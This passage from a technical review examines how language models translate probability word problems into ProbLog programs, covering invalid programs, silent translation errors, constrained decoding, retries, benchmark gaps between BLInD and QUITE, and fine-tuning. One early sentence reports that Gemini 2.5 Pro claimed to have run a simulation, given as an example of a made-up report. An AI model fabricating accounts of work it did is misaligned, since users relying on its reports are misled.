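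The number of tokens a model must write also grows with the network. If a model solved the chain of ten events by summing the full joint distribution, at 20 tokens per multiplication, it would have to write about 92,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 Claude Sonnet 4.5 could write in one response. Summing out one variable at a time avoids this for a chain, but it helps less in a densely connected network, where exact inference is hard by any method. A solver has limits there too, but it can handle much larger networks because it can do millions of multiplications in the time a model takes to write one.

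Cost may not matter much for small networks, but a more lasting objection is that there is no program to inspect. A reader can partly make up for this by following the chain of thought and looking for mistakes, but few people would read 39,000 tokens to check one probability, and some companies show users only a summary. A made-up report can also look just like a real one, as with the simulation that Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed to have run. When a model has learned to state a probability immediately, there is nothing to check except the number.

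A program also ensures that answers to different questions are consistent, because they all follow from the same statements. Filbry and colleagues tested whether language models' answers about future events are consistent too. For example, a film can't be more likely to get a rating of at least 95% than one of at least 90%. When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, almost every model broke each such rule in more than half of the cases. Within a single conversation, the two newer models rarely did.

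The researchers see their results as a reason to give models more freedom, and think strict frameworks that do the updating for a model may no longer be necessary. But they would still give the model tools such as Python, and recommend keeping an explicit record of its current probabilities so that its answers stay consistent and people can check them.

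## How generated programs fail and how they can be repaired

A generated ProbLog program can fail in two ways. It can be invalid, in which case ProbLog rejects it and the user gets no answer, or it can contain a translation error, in which case it runs but its meaning differs from that of the text. Translation errors are harder to notice because the program still returns a probability that looks as exact as a correct one. Developers have found several good ways to prevent or repair invalid programs, but most of these do little about translation errors.

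### Programs that ProbLog rejects

Schrader and colleagues name two main causes of failure in their fine-tuned model's programs: syntax errors and names that no statement defines. Both can easily happen with the gallstones problem. The text gives the probability of gallstones as 15.31%, and a model might copy the percent sign:

```
15.31%::gallstones.
0.3925::flatulence :- gallstones.
```

In ProbLog, a percent sign starts a comment, so the solver skips the rest of the first line. This leaves 15.31 followed directly by the second statement, causing a syntax error.

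In the next example, each line is correct ProbLog on its own:

```
0.3925::flatulence :- gallstones.
evidence(has_flatulence).
```

ProbLog rejects the program because no fact or rule defines `has_flatulence`. But it catches this kind of mistake only in the name itself, not in the value that follows in brackets. Suppose a model uses the amylase ranges as labels, and turns the backwards range from 1400 to 500 around in the premises but not in the query:

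```
0.9346::amylase('0-299');
0.0467::amylase('300-499');
0.0187::amylase('500-1400') :- gallstones.

query(amylase('1400-500')).
```

The program defines `amylase`, so ProbLog accepts the query. But no rule can make this atom true, so its probability is 0 under the closed-world assumption. An inconsistent label can cause either kind of failure, depending on where it occurs.

### Programs that run with the wrong meaning

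A wrong answer of exactly 0 might at least make a user suspicious. Other translation errors leave most answers intact. For example, a model that is used to yes-or-no events might replace the annotated disjunctions for amylase with a separate rule for each level:

```
0.9346::amylase(normal)    :- gallstones.
0.0467::amylase(high)      :- gallstones.
0.0187::amylase(very_high) :- gallstones.

0.9730::amylase(normal)    :- \+ gallstones.
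0.0169::amylase(high)      :- \+ gallstones.
0.0101::amylase(very_high) :- \+ gallstones.
```

Every number matches the text. The original question still gets the right answer, 1.13%, because it involves only one of the three levels and the rules for that level have the right probabilities.

Now suppose that the only observation is a blood test showing that the level is not normal, which we write as `evidence(amylase(normal), false).` In the correct program, the probability of this observation is

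0.1531 × 0.0654 + 0.8469 × 0.0270 = 0.03288

A very high level is never normal, so the joint probability is simply that of a very high level:

0.1531 × 0.0187 + 0.8469 × 0.0101 = 0.01142

Dividing the second figure by the first gives 34.7%. In the faulty program the observation has the same probability, but the rules make independent choices. A very high level and a level that is not normal are now separate events, and their probabilities multiply:

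0.1531 × 0.0654 × 0.0187 + 0.8469 × 0.0270 × 0.0101 = 0.000418

The answer is 0.000418 / 0.03288, or about 1.3%. The observation affects the probability of a very high amylase level only by raising the probability of gallstones from 15% to 30%. Under the faulty program, a patient whose level is not normal has a 96% chance of having no amylase level at all.

The questions in QUITE could not reveal this error in the gallstones network. Each observation in these questions gives a variable a particular value, such as a high amylase level, and the faulty program answers every question of this form correctly. The error would show up in a larger network where another variable depends on amylase, because a patient with two levels at once could trigger the rules for both. A good score on a fixed set of questions is therefore weaker evidence that a program is correct than it seems, particularly if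 people plan to reuse it for new questions.

### How often each failure occurred

Nafar and colleagues report how many of the ProbLog programs generated by two of their models ran. The table compares these counts with the number of correct answers, out of 100 questions for each number of events.

| Model | Outcome | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
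| GPT-3.5 | ran | 99 | 98 | 94 | 90 | 87 | 79 | 80 | 72 | 62 |
| GPT-3.5 | correct | 87 | 82 | 88 | 75 | 59 | 52 | 46 | 38 | 35 |
| Llama 3 70B | ran | 90 | 95 | 92 | 87 | 95 | 94 | 88 | 82 | 77 |
| Llama 3 70B | correct | 90 | 95 | 92 | 87 | 95 | 94 | 87 | 82 | 78 |

Llama 3's programs nearly always gave the right answer when they ran. (For ten events, the reported number of correct answers is one higher than the number of programs that ran, so the figures must contain a small error.) Of GPT-3.5's 900 programs, 139 were invalid and another 199 ran but gave a wrong answer. There are no such figures for GPT-4, but it answered at least 96% of the questions correctly for every network size, so at least 96% of its programs must have run.

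The choice of language affects whether faulty programs more often fail to run or run and give wrong answers. When GPT-3.5 wrote its arithmetic in Python, at least 90% of the programs ran at every network size, but only 19% of the answers were correct on average. A Python program can still run when its formula is wrong. In ProbLog, the model made fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of them stopped the program from running.

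In QUITE, both models that wrote ProbLog failed more often by producing programs that did not run than by producing programs that ran but gave wrong answers. Among programs that ran, the prompted GPT-4 Turbo was right 80% of the time (19.2 / 24.0) and the fine-tuned Mistral 76% (54.5 / 71.4). Fine-tuning therefore improved results by increasing the share of programs that ran, from 24% to 71%.

But the two accuracy figures cover different sets of questions, and GPT-4's is based on only about 55 of the 230, probably the easier ones. To match the fine-tuned model's 54.5% overall, GPT-4 would have needed to answer 46% of the remaining questions correctly, and it is unclear whether it could have.

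Long texts lead to both invalid programs and programs that run but give wrong answers. When the researchers supplied the premises, the fine-tuned model wrote fewer invalid programs, and its accuracy among programs that ran rose from 76% to 94%.

If a model gets each statement right 98% of the time, and mistakes are independent, it gets all 34 premises of the median network in QUITE right about half the time (0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.50). Suppose half of the mistakes make a program invalid and the other half are translation errors. Then 29% of the programs are invalid, 21% run with a translation error and 50% are correct. Repairing every mistake that makes a program invalid would raise the share of correct programs to 71%. It would also raise the share that run with a translation error, and so may give a wrong answer, from 21% to 29%, because some of the invalid programs also contain translation errors.

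All these figures come from models released in 2023 and 2024. Newer models can write ordinary Prolog with little trouble, so invalid programs are probably less common now, but nobody seems to have published comparable rates for ProbLog.

### Constraining what the model can write

Grammar-constrained decoding is one way to prevent syntax errors. A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. At each step, a parser reads the unfinished program and determines which tokens the language's grammar allows next. The system removes all other tokens and the model chooses among the rest, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) explains.

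Suppose the model has written `0.3925::flatulence` and next gives a probability of 50% to "if", 30% to `:-`, 10% to a full stop and 10% to other, invalid tokens. ProbLog doesn't use "if" this way, so the system removes it and the other invalid tokens, then scales up the remaining probabilities to 75% for `:-` and 25% for the full stop.

The model can no longer make a syntax error at this point, but it has a one in four chance of making a translation error. If it writes a full stop, the statement becomes `0.3925::flatulence.`, which applies to every patient, with or without gallstones. The program runs but gives 1.09% instead of 1.13%. The constraint makes the right continuation the most likely one, but it doesn't take the meaning of the text into account.

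Research on other languages confirms that a valid program can still give a wrong answer. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) presents a method that guarantees correct syntax. In tests on database queries and a logic for statements about time, the syntax was always correct, but accuracy still depended on how the system searched for the most probable output. *Projectional Decoding* (2026) tested programs that answer questions about a structured description of a scene. Constraining the syntax improved accuracy only for the smallest model, which had 4 billion parameters.

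*BenchCLAMP* (2022) found that constraints helped fine-tuned models by 2.7% on average when there was little training data, and by less than 1% when there was plenty. Fine-tuning on enough programs mostly teaches a model the grammar, which leaves fewer errors for constraints to prevent. In some settings the constraints made results worse. The grammars came from the training data and sometimes ruled out correct programs that contained something new.

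Constrained decoding also has practical difficulties. A model's tokens don't exactly match the symbols of a programming language, and *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) warns that forcing an unnatural boundary between tokens can make a model behave oddly. The method also needs access to token probabilities, which companies often don't provide. *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (2024) avoids this problem by using a small local model to rewrite a larger model's draft under the constraint. When GPT-4 had to write out the grammatical structure of sentences as trees, this raised the share of valid trees from 86.0% to 92.5%, but the main accuracy score stayed about the same, at 71.9 before and 71.5 after.

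An ordinary grammar does not prevent undefined names, because `has_flatulence` is as grammatical as `flatulence`. Schrader and colleagues suggest allowing only valid names at each point. This would be easy for the observation and the question, since by then the program contains all the names the model may use. For the gallstones problem, the grammar could be:

```
observation = "evidence(" atom ", " truth ")."
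question    = "query(" atom ")."
truth       = "true" | "false"
atom        = "gallstones" | "flatulence" | "amylase(normal)"
            | "amylase(high)" | "amylase(very_high)"
```

This would also rule out the backwards range, which ProbLog accepts. However, every text needs its own grammar. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls earlier methods impractical when grammars change often, because each new grammar takes a lot of preparation, and presents a method that avoids most of it.

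A list of valid names would have limited benefit for QUITE, because only 6.9% of the fine-tuned model's programs were invalid when it had the correct premises. The list would not help with writing the premises, because the model creates the names in that step.

### Building the program from parts

Another approach is to let the model fill in the content while an ordinary program writes the code. *NL2Logic* (Putra, Basuki and colleagues, 2026) does this for first-order logic. The system classifies a sentence by its outermost structure, such as "A or B" or "everyone who does A does B". It then rewrites the parts as separate sentences and repeats the process until each part states a single fact. This produces a syntax tree, which records how the parts fit together. An ordinary program goes through the tree twice, first to declare all the names and then to write the formulas.

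Putra and colleagues compared this with grammar-constrained decoding, using Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters. The table shows results on FOLIO, a set of logic problems in English. In each problem, the task is to decide whether a conclusion follows from the premises, contradicts them, or does neither.

| Model | Valid syntax: constrained decoding (%) | Valid syntax: NL2Logic (%) | Correct answers: constrained decoding (%) | Correct answers: NL2Logic (%) |
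|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 56 | 92 | 27 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 96 | 12 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77 | 98 | 53 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 53 | 92 | 34 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 81 | 99 | 61 | 40 |

Putra and colleagues explain the low validity rates for constrained decoding by noting that a formula can follow the grammar and still be unusable, for instance because it uses names inconsistently. Building a tree largely solved this problem, but it produced far fewer correct answers for the two larger Gemma models. NL2Logic's scores on FOLIO are not much higher than the roughly one third that guessing would get if the three possible answers were equally common.

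NL2Logic worked much better on ProofWriter, another set of logic problems. When Putra and colleagues added it to Logic-LM, an existing system, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's programs that ran rose from 90% to 99%, and accuracy rose from 40% to 91%. Most of the accuracy gain must have come from better translation, since 90% of the programs already ran. Working on one small part at a time seems to help when sentences break down naturally into clauses, and to hurt when they don't.

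The remaining errors are mostly about meaning. The system often mistranslates words with a hidden negation, such as "unaware", and one of the paper's diagrams unintentionally includes an example. In the original sentence, Rina is either a student unaware that caffeine is a drug, or not a student and aware of it. The printed formula is syntactically valid, but it means that she is either a student and aware, or neither.

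The same idea might suit ProbLog better than first-order logic, because premises about probabilities all have the same simple structure. For premise 4, a model would only have to fill in a form:

```
variable:   amylase
condition:  gallstones = yes
values:     normal 0.9346, high 0.0467, very_high 0.0187
```

An ordinary program, like the converter that produced QUITE's reference programs, could turn this form into an annotated disjunction without syntax errors and would never write three separate rules by mistake. The model would still have to choose consistent names and put the right numbers in the right places. Many companies' models can now produce such forms reliably, but nobody seems to have tested the approach on QUITE.

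### Error messages and repeated attempts

When a program is invalid, a developer can also let the model try again, for example by showing it the error message. If ProbLog reports that nothing defines `has_flatulence`, the model can find `flatulence` in its program and correct the name. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* describes a version in which the model can run code while working on its answer and use the results to revise it.

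An error message says where a program failed, but there may be several ways to make the error go away. The model could instead add the missing name as a new fact:

```
0.5::has_flatulence.
evidence(has_flatulence).
```

The program now runs, but the observation isn't connected to the rest of it. ProbLog returns 1.14%, the probability of a very high amylase level when nothing is observed. This answer would count as correct under BLInD's tolerance of 0.01 but not under QUITE's stricter standard.

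Feedback of this kind helps only if invalid code is the main problem. This is probably why retries after syntax errors helped GPT-4o with one set of Prolog problems but not with the other in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*

The simplest option is to discard an invalid program and sample a new one, without telling the model what went wrong. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* allows up to 20 independent tries and cites *Reliable Reasoning Beyond Natural Language* (Borazjanizadeh and Piantadosi, 2024) as a precedent. Borazjanizadeh and Piantadosi prompted language models to write all the relevant information in a problem as Prolog code, then left the deduction to Prolog. This considerably improved results on school mathematics and a test about following directions.

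Repeated sampling looks very promising for QUITE at first. About 24% of GPT-4's programs ran. If each try were independent, the chance that at least one of five programs runs would be

1 − 0.76⁵ ≈ 0.75

If 80% of these programs gave the right answer, GPT-4 would score 60%, more than the fine-tuned model scores with one try. But there are good reasons to doubt that the tries would be independent.

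Schrader and colleagues set GPT-4's temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its tokens, to zero. At zero the model always picks the most probable token, so a second try would produce nearly the same program as the first. A higher temperature would give more varied programs, but it might also introduce new mistakes.

Some questions are also much harder than others. Suppose GPT-4 has an 80% chance of writing a valid program for one fifth of the questions and a 10% chance for the rest. The average is still 24%, but five tries now produce a valid program for only 53% of the questions:

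0.2 × (1 − 0.2⁵) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 0.53

In the extreme case, where the model always succeeds on 24% of the questions and always fails on the others, more tries would not help. Any additional programs would also tend to be for harder questions, so fewer than 80% of them might give the right answer.

Finally, models tend to repeat their mistakes. In *RefineStat*, Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic (2026) had small models write programs in PyMC, a Python library for statistical models. The models kept using an outdated name for the standard deviation even after the system had rejected it, probably because it was so common in their training data. One model produced no usable program for any of five datasets, even with five tries at each using different random seeds.

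Choosing the first program that runs can favour translation errors. A model that leaves out a difficult premise has fewer chances to make a syntax error, so its program is more likely to run. For instance, if it leaves out the probability of flatulence without gallstones, the program runs but returns the wrong answer, 1.87%.

### Checks that can catch translation errors

The repairs described so far rely on the grammar or the solver's response, neither of which contains information about the original text. Some systems also check aspects of a program's meaning. According to *AGDecode* (2026), such methods test whether an unfinished program can still become one with a required property, which is more complex and slower than checking the syntax.

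RefineStat is the closest example to ProbLog because it also deals with probabilistic programs. After the model writes a statement, the system checks that every distribution in it exists and has the right parameters, that all variables are defined, and that the values make sense (for example, that a probability lies between 0 and 1). If a statement fails, the system has the model rewrite only that statement.

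With no constraints, 10% to 11% of the programs ran, depending on the temperature. A grammar raised this to 21%, and the full set of checks raised it to between 45% and 50%. When Kanda and colleagues removed the checks one after another, removing the parameter check caused the largest drop, from 50% to 35.5%. Most of the programs that still failed had problems with PyMC's sampling procedure, which ProbLog avoids by calculating probabilities exactly.

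Such a check can still miss a statement that looks reasonable but is wrong. Kanda and colleagues give the example of a program that uses the variance where PyMC expects its square root, the standard deviation. Both are positive numbers, so the program may still run, but with far too much or too little uncertainty.

RefineStat therefore also tests the finished program against data. It runs seven statistical checks, including whether the results are stable and whether the program can predict observations. If a program passes fewer than five, the language model rewrites part of it. The whole process uses about twice as many tokens as writing a program once. In one case the rewriting changed which variable the program was meant to predict. This is acceptable when the aim is to find a statistical model that fits the data, but it would be a serious error in a translation task.

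A ProbLog program translated from a text usually has no data to test it against, but it does have the text. At least three checks could be automated:

- **Totals:** the stated probabilities of each variable's values add up to one under every condition.
- **Exactly one value:** a patient can't have two amylase levels at once, or none.
- **Premises:** for each premise, the program returns the stated probabilities when its condition is entered as evidence. If the patient has no gallstones, for example, the probability of a very high amylase level must be 1.01%.

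The table applies these checks to the correct gallstones program and three faulty ones.

| Program | Answer to the original question | Totals | Exactly one value | Premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 1.13% | pass | pass | pass |
| separate rules for the amylase levels | 1.13% | pass | fail | pass |
| no rule for flatulence without gallstones | 1.87% | pass | pass | fail |
| amylase figures swapped between the two groups | 1.75% | pass | pass | fail |

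The separate amylase rules pass the check on premises because they reproduce every number in the text. What they leave out is that the levels exclude each other, which the text never says because any reader would assume it. One extra rule is enough to expose the error:

```
no_level :- \+ amylase(normal), \+ amylase(high),
            \+ amylase(very_high).
query(no_level).
```

The correct program returns 0 and the faulty one 3.2%.

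The check on premises is the most useful of the three but the hardest to automate. It requires rereading each premise to determine what the program should return, and if another language model does this, it can make mistakes too. A second reading helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If both models make the same mistake on "unless gallstones are absent", the faulty program will pass the check.

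## Why the prompting results differ so widely

GPT-4 wrote ProbLog well enough to answer 98% of the questions in Nafar and colleagues' study but only 19% in Schrader and colleagues' study. An older model does not explain the lower score, because Schrader and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024, while Nafar and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023.

Most of the gap in the prompting results comes from programs that failed to run. On BLInD, at least 96% of GPT-4's programs ran at each network size, but on QUITE only about 24% did.

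### Which differences could make programs invalid

The table lists the main differences between the two tests.

| | BLInD | QUITE | Could it make programs invalid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked programs in the prompt | three | none | yes, if the model doesn't know the syntax |
| Text | fixed templates | varied wording | yes, through inconsistent names |
| Values per variable | two | several (2.9 on average in the test set) | yes, because they need annotated disjunctions |
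| Length | at most 38 stated probabilities | up to 119 premises | yes, because there is more to get wrong |
| Parents per variable | at most one | up to three | yes, because conditions repeat more names |
| Accepted error | 0.01 | one part in 10,000 | no |

The accepted margin of error is easy to rule out as an explanation, because ProbLog rejects an invalid program without returning an answer to compare with the correct one. Only 4.8% of GPT-4 Turbo's attempts on QUITE ran and gave a wrong answer. Accepting every number that ProbLog returned would have raised the score only to 24%.

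Length matters less than the table suggests. BLInD uses two sentences for each row of a probability table and QUITE only one, so BLInD's longest texts cover 19 rows, compared with an average of 27 in QUITE's test networks. (The network with 119 premises must be in the training set. It would push the standard deviation of the test networks' premise counts above 30, but the paper gives 23.2.)

GPT-4's score of 96% on BLInD's longest texts implies, as calculated earlier, about one mistake in 470 statements. Even if every such mistake stopped the program, the share of valid programs for 27.3 premises would be

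0.96^(27.3/19) ≈ 0.94

GPT-4 Turbo would have to make such a mistake in about one premise in 20 to get down to 24%. This estimate assumes that mistakes are independent, which they probably aren't, since a model that misunderstands the syntax will misuse it throughout. But the extra length alone can't explain the result.

Extra parents probably aren't the main cause either, since GPT-4 scored 97% on the CLADDER questions, where some variables have two.

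The remaining possible explanations are the missing examples, the varied wording and the larger number of values. A few worked programs would show a model how to write an annotated disjunction and record an observation. In the Prolog tests described earlier, one worked program raised GPT-4o's scores by 24 and 40 points.

Varied wording makes it harder to use names consistently. One premise of the gallstones problem says that a patient is "likely to have gallstones", while another begins "If gallstones are present". A model that stays close to the wording might write:

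```
0.1531::has_gallstones.
0.3925::flatulence :- gallstones_present.
```

ProbLog rejects the program because nothing defines `gallstones_present`. In BLInD, the model can simply copy the names from the text.

The published results don't show whether the missing examples or the varied wording mattered more. Schrader and colleagues identify syntax errors and undefined names as the main causes of failure, but only for their fine-tuned model. They say that GPT-4 Turbo made many "parsing errors", which could mean either problem, because they also use "parsing" for translating the text. Counting each type of ProbLog error message for the roughly 175 invalid programs would help to answer this. For now, the missing examples seem the most likely main cause, and the varied wording probably added to the problem.

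### The controls missing from QUITE

Schrader and colleagues prompted GPT-4 Turbo "to substantiate the need for fine-tuning". A proper test of that need would compare the same model with and without fine-tuning. The table shows which combinations of model and method they reported for writing ProbLog from numerical premises, with the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No worked programs | A few worked programs | Fine-tuned |
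|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | not reported | not reported | 54.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 19.2 | not reported | not reported |

The two reported scores come from models of different sizes, made by different companies. Mistral was also trained on hundreds of reference translations into ProbLog, while GPT-4 Turbo was given none. GPT-4 Turbo's low score might mean that it needed training, or only that it needed examples of correct programs in its prompt.

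BLInD partly fills one gap in the table. Nafar and colleagues found that a slightly earlier version of Mistral 7B got only about 1% of the answers right, even when given three worked programs. It would be unlikely to do better on QUITE's harder text, so fine-tuning probably improved Mistral's score by around 50 points. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning can make a small model useful, but it doesn't show whether a large model needs it.

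Schrader and colleagues may have an answer to the complaint about missing examples. They report in a footnote that adding one example to the prompt brought no consistent improvement in preliminary experiments. But the footnote is attached to their description of prompting a model for the probability directly, and their description of the ProbLog prompt has no such remark. An example with only a question and a number shows little about how to find the number, whereas a worked program shows the notation the model has to use. The footnote is therefore weak evidence about prompting for ProbLog, even if the researchers also tried an example there.

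The comparison also leaves out how unreliable fine-tuning can be. According to the instructions published with the researchers' code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *quite-emnlp24*, the ProbLog training is "really, really unstable". Even with identical settings, a training run may produce a model that doesn't work, though a few runs should produce at least one that works well. A developer may therefore have to train the model several times, and needs test questions to recognise a good version. Prompting has a similar but smaller problem, since Nafar and colleagues also found their three examples by trial and error.

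### Ten networks behind 230 questions

As noted earlier, the QUITE scores are less precise than the number of questions suggests, because all the questions about a network share the same premises. If all 230 questions were independent, the standard error of a score p would be

√(p(1 − p) / 230)

This gives 2.6 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo's 19.2% and 3.3 points for the fine-tuned Mistral's 54.5%.

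Statisticians describe the effect of the shared premises with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if questions about the same network are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With an average of 23 questions for each of the ten networks, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + 22ρ)

The table shows the resulting standard errors in percentage points.

| Correlation within a network | GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned |
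|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 11.4 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 15.7 |

Nobody has published the correlation. If it were 0.5 and the two scores varied independently, the 95% confidence interval for the fine-tuned model's 35-point lead would run from about 7 to 64 points. The lead is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The 4.8-point standard deviation that Schrader and colleagues report for Mistral presumably comes from repeated training runs, all tested on the same ten networks, so it doesn't include this uncertainty.

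Only more networks would make the score much more precise. The researchers have released several thousand unused questions about the same networks, but with a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number would reduce GPT-4 Turbo's standard error only from 9.0 to 8.8 points.

*DatalogBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) handles a similar problem by running each model three times on 136 programming tasks, averaging the results for each task, and calculating confidence intervals from repeated random samples of the tasks. For QUITE, one would sample networks instead.

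None of this explains the difference between 98% and 19%. The two scores are more than six standard errors apart, even using the table's largest standard error for GPT-4 Turbo, 12.5 points.

### Newer models and little-used languages

There seems to be no published test of a model from 2025 or 2026 translating text into ProbLog. The closest evidence comes from Datalog, a relative of Prolog used to query databases and analyse software, which has facts and rules but no probabilities. Li and colleagues had six model configurations write programs for Soufflé, a Datalog system, given a question in English and the names and argument types of the input and output relations. The table shows the percentage of programs that Soufflé accepted and the percentage that produced exactly the right output on unseen data.

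| Model | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.5 | 65.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.5 | 64.2 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 74.3 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.5 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, with reasoning | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, without reasoning | 67.9 | 43.4 |

Even models from 2026 often write invalid programs in a little-used language when they have only one attempt and no feedback. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote fewer valid programs when it reasoned before answering than when it didn't. These results make GPT-4 Turbo's trouble with ProbLog less surprising.

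Adding an example to the prompt raised the share of correct programs by about six percentage points on average. The example contained input data and the expected output but no code, so the study did not measure how much a worked program would help.

More than half of the invalid programs failed because the model invented a helper relation and then didn't declare it or give it consistent types. Another quarter contained mistakes in Soufflé's dialect, such as notation borrowed from other languages. Worked programs could plausibly prevent many of these mistakes. ProbLog doesn't require declarations, so the first problem would not occur in the same form. Still, both results suggest that models have trouble keeping track of names they invent.

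Access to the compiler helped much more than the example did. Li and colleagues also tested GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 as coding agents that could run programs and had up to four rounds of feedback. Over 99% of their final programs were valid, and the share of correct programs rose to 83.1% for GPT 5.6 Sol and 86.8% for Claude Opus 5. Most of the remaining errors were in tasks with recursion, where a relation is defined in terms of itself. Both agents got at least 97% right on the 46 tasks that needed neither recursion nor helper relations. A Bayesian network also needs no recursion and usually no helper relations.

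This suggests that a current agent could do very well on QUITE without fine-tuning, but there are two reasons for caution. The Datalog programs average only about five rules, and the prompt names the main relations, whereas in QUITE a model has to choose the names itself and use them consistently across dozens of premises. The agents could also compare their results with a sample of the correct output, but someone who asks a new probability question has no answer to check against.

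Experience with Soufflé, another Datalog system, gives some support to fine-tuning. *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization* (2026) describes a tool that finds relevant code in large software projects by having a language model write Soufflé programs. According to the paper, these programs often contain errors, especially if the model isn't fine-tuned for Datalog. Some errors break no syntax or type rules but lead to empty results. The paper reports that few-shot prompting can't reliably prevent them and that models struggle to correct them even after repeated feedback.

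*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) prompts a language model to describe how the variables depend on each other, then to write a program in the probabilistic language WebPPL. The system generates several candidate programs and keeps the one with the highest score. This shows that prompting can produce usable probabilistic programs, but the language model also supplies background knowledge, so the task differs from translating a text that states every probability.

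### The same model with and without fine-tuning

The experiments on answer set programming provide the kind of comparison that QUITE lacks. There, an elaborate series of prompts helped Llama 3.3 70B about as much as fine-tuning did, which makes it risky to judge prompting by a single prompt without examples. (With only 74 puzzles, each score has a standard error of almost 6 points, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped more.)

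Solver feedback can have a similar effect. In the same study, Schrader and colleagues had models write five alternatives at each step and kept the one the solver rated highest. The rating penalised errors and contradictions, and favoured programs that left fewer possible solutions. This raised GPT-4.1-mini from 39.2% to 55.4% without training, the same score the fine-tuned Llama achieved with one attempt per step. Feedback also raised the fine-tuned Llama to 62.7%, so training can still be useful when feedback is available.

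The rating would not transfer directly to ProbLog. A logic puzzle has one solution, and each correct clue rules out some alternatives, so the solver can be used to check whether a program is making progress. A new premise about amylase doesn't narrow the answer in this way. ProbLog could still reject invalid alternatives, but choosing between valid ones would require checks against the text.

### An experiment that could settle the question

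Two more tests would reveal much about the cause of the gap. One would give a model the BLInD questions without any worked programs, and the other would give it the QUITE questions with three worked programs. If examples are the main cause, the model should do much worse than usual on BLInD and much better on QUITE. If the text is the main cause, BLInD should still be easy and QUITE still hard.

Researchers could also separate the effects of wording and notation by changing one feature of QUITE at a time. One version could use the template sentences that QUITE's creators started from, which would remove the variation in wording but keep the same networks, lengths and values. Another could merge each variable's values into two, so that the programs no longer need annotated disjunctions.

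Finding out whether fine-tuning is necessary takes a larger experiment. It should include at least one small and one large model that researchers can fine-tune, and test each of them before and after training under the same conditions:

| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Instructions only | the text and a request for ProbLog |
| Worked programs | three complete programs from the training networks |
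| Documentation | the worked programs and a short guide to ProbLog |
| Feedback | all of the above, plus ProbLog's error messages and a few more attempts |

The worked programs should include variables with several values and several parents, which the BLInD examples don't cover. The experiment could also include a current closed model without fine-tuning, to show what people can achieve by prompting alone. In the feedback condition, agents should be free to look things up, as Claude did in *Case study* when it had trouble with a difficult proof and read the proof checker's source code.

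The researchers should report invalid programs, wrong answers and translation errors separately, and test on more than ten networks. They could do this with QUITE's existing 30 networks by dividing them into three groups and running the experiment three times, each time training on two groups and testing on the third. Parts of the same original network would have to stay in the same group. Every network would then be used for testing once, which would reduce the standard errors by about 40%. To reduce them further, the researchers could add networks from the public collections that QUITE draws on.

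If worked programs and error messages bring a large model close to its fine-tuned score, developers who can use such a model have little reason to fine-tune. If a large gap remains on varied text even with error messages, training must teach the model something about translation that examples in a prompt do not. The result may well differ between large and small models, so the experiment needs both.

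## Training on reference programs or on correct answers

Supervised fine-tuning, the method used for QUITE, trains the model to match reference programs. Reinforcement learning from execution runs programs the model writes and rewards those that return the right answer. It needs no reference programs, but rewarding only the answer does not favour a faithful program over an unfaithful one that returns the same number.

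### Imitating a reference program

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to increase

J = Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the text and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the reference program. P is the probability the model gives each token, given the text and the tokens before it. Every token provides feedback, so the model can learn from each line even if it can't yet write a complete program that runs.

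The drawback is that the reference is only one of many correct programs. The seven statements of the gallstones program can appear in 5,040 orders without any change in meaning. If the reference continues with a rule for flatulence, and the model gives 50% probability to that rule and 50% to an equally correct rule for amylase, training makes the amylase rule less likely. The same happens to the name `highest` if the reference uses `very_high`. A wrong digit in a probability would make the answer wrong, yet it may increase the training loss no more than a harmless difference in naming. In QUITE, the order causes little trouble because the programs follow the order of the premises, but the names are still arbitrary.

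Yang, Chen and Tam (2024) studied the problem of statement order in ordinary Prolog in *Arithmetic Reasoning with LLM*. They had GPT-4 write programs for GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, and corrected the faulty ones by hand. They then fine-tuned three models with 7 billion parameters, either on these programs alone or on these programs plus copies with the statements reordered. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and its first column gives the results of fine-tuning on solutions in English for comparison.

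| Model | English solutions | Prolog | Prolog with reordered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 33.8 | 41.5 | 51.0 |
| Code Llama | 37.5 | 55.0 | 59.0 |
| Mistral | 58.9 | 66.3 | 70.2 |

The copies helped only when the prompt had a slightly different instruction. With the same instruction, they made the results worse, probably because the model then saw several correct outputs for one input.

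Most of Llama 2's gain from the copies came from how Yang and colleagues chose the best version of each model. They used the loss (the negative of J) on held-out problems, but the training data included reordered solutions to these problems. After fixing this and choosing by accuracy instead, they got 47.9% without the copies and 51.3% with them. Accuracy kept improving during training even after the loss began to rise, so the loss was a poor guide to whether the programs were right. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on Python programs gave 55.1%, better than either version of Prolog.

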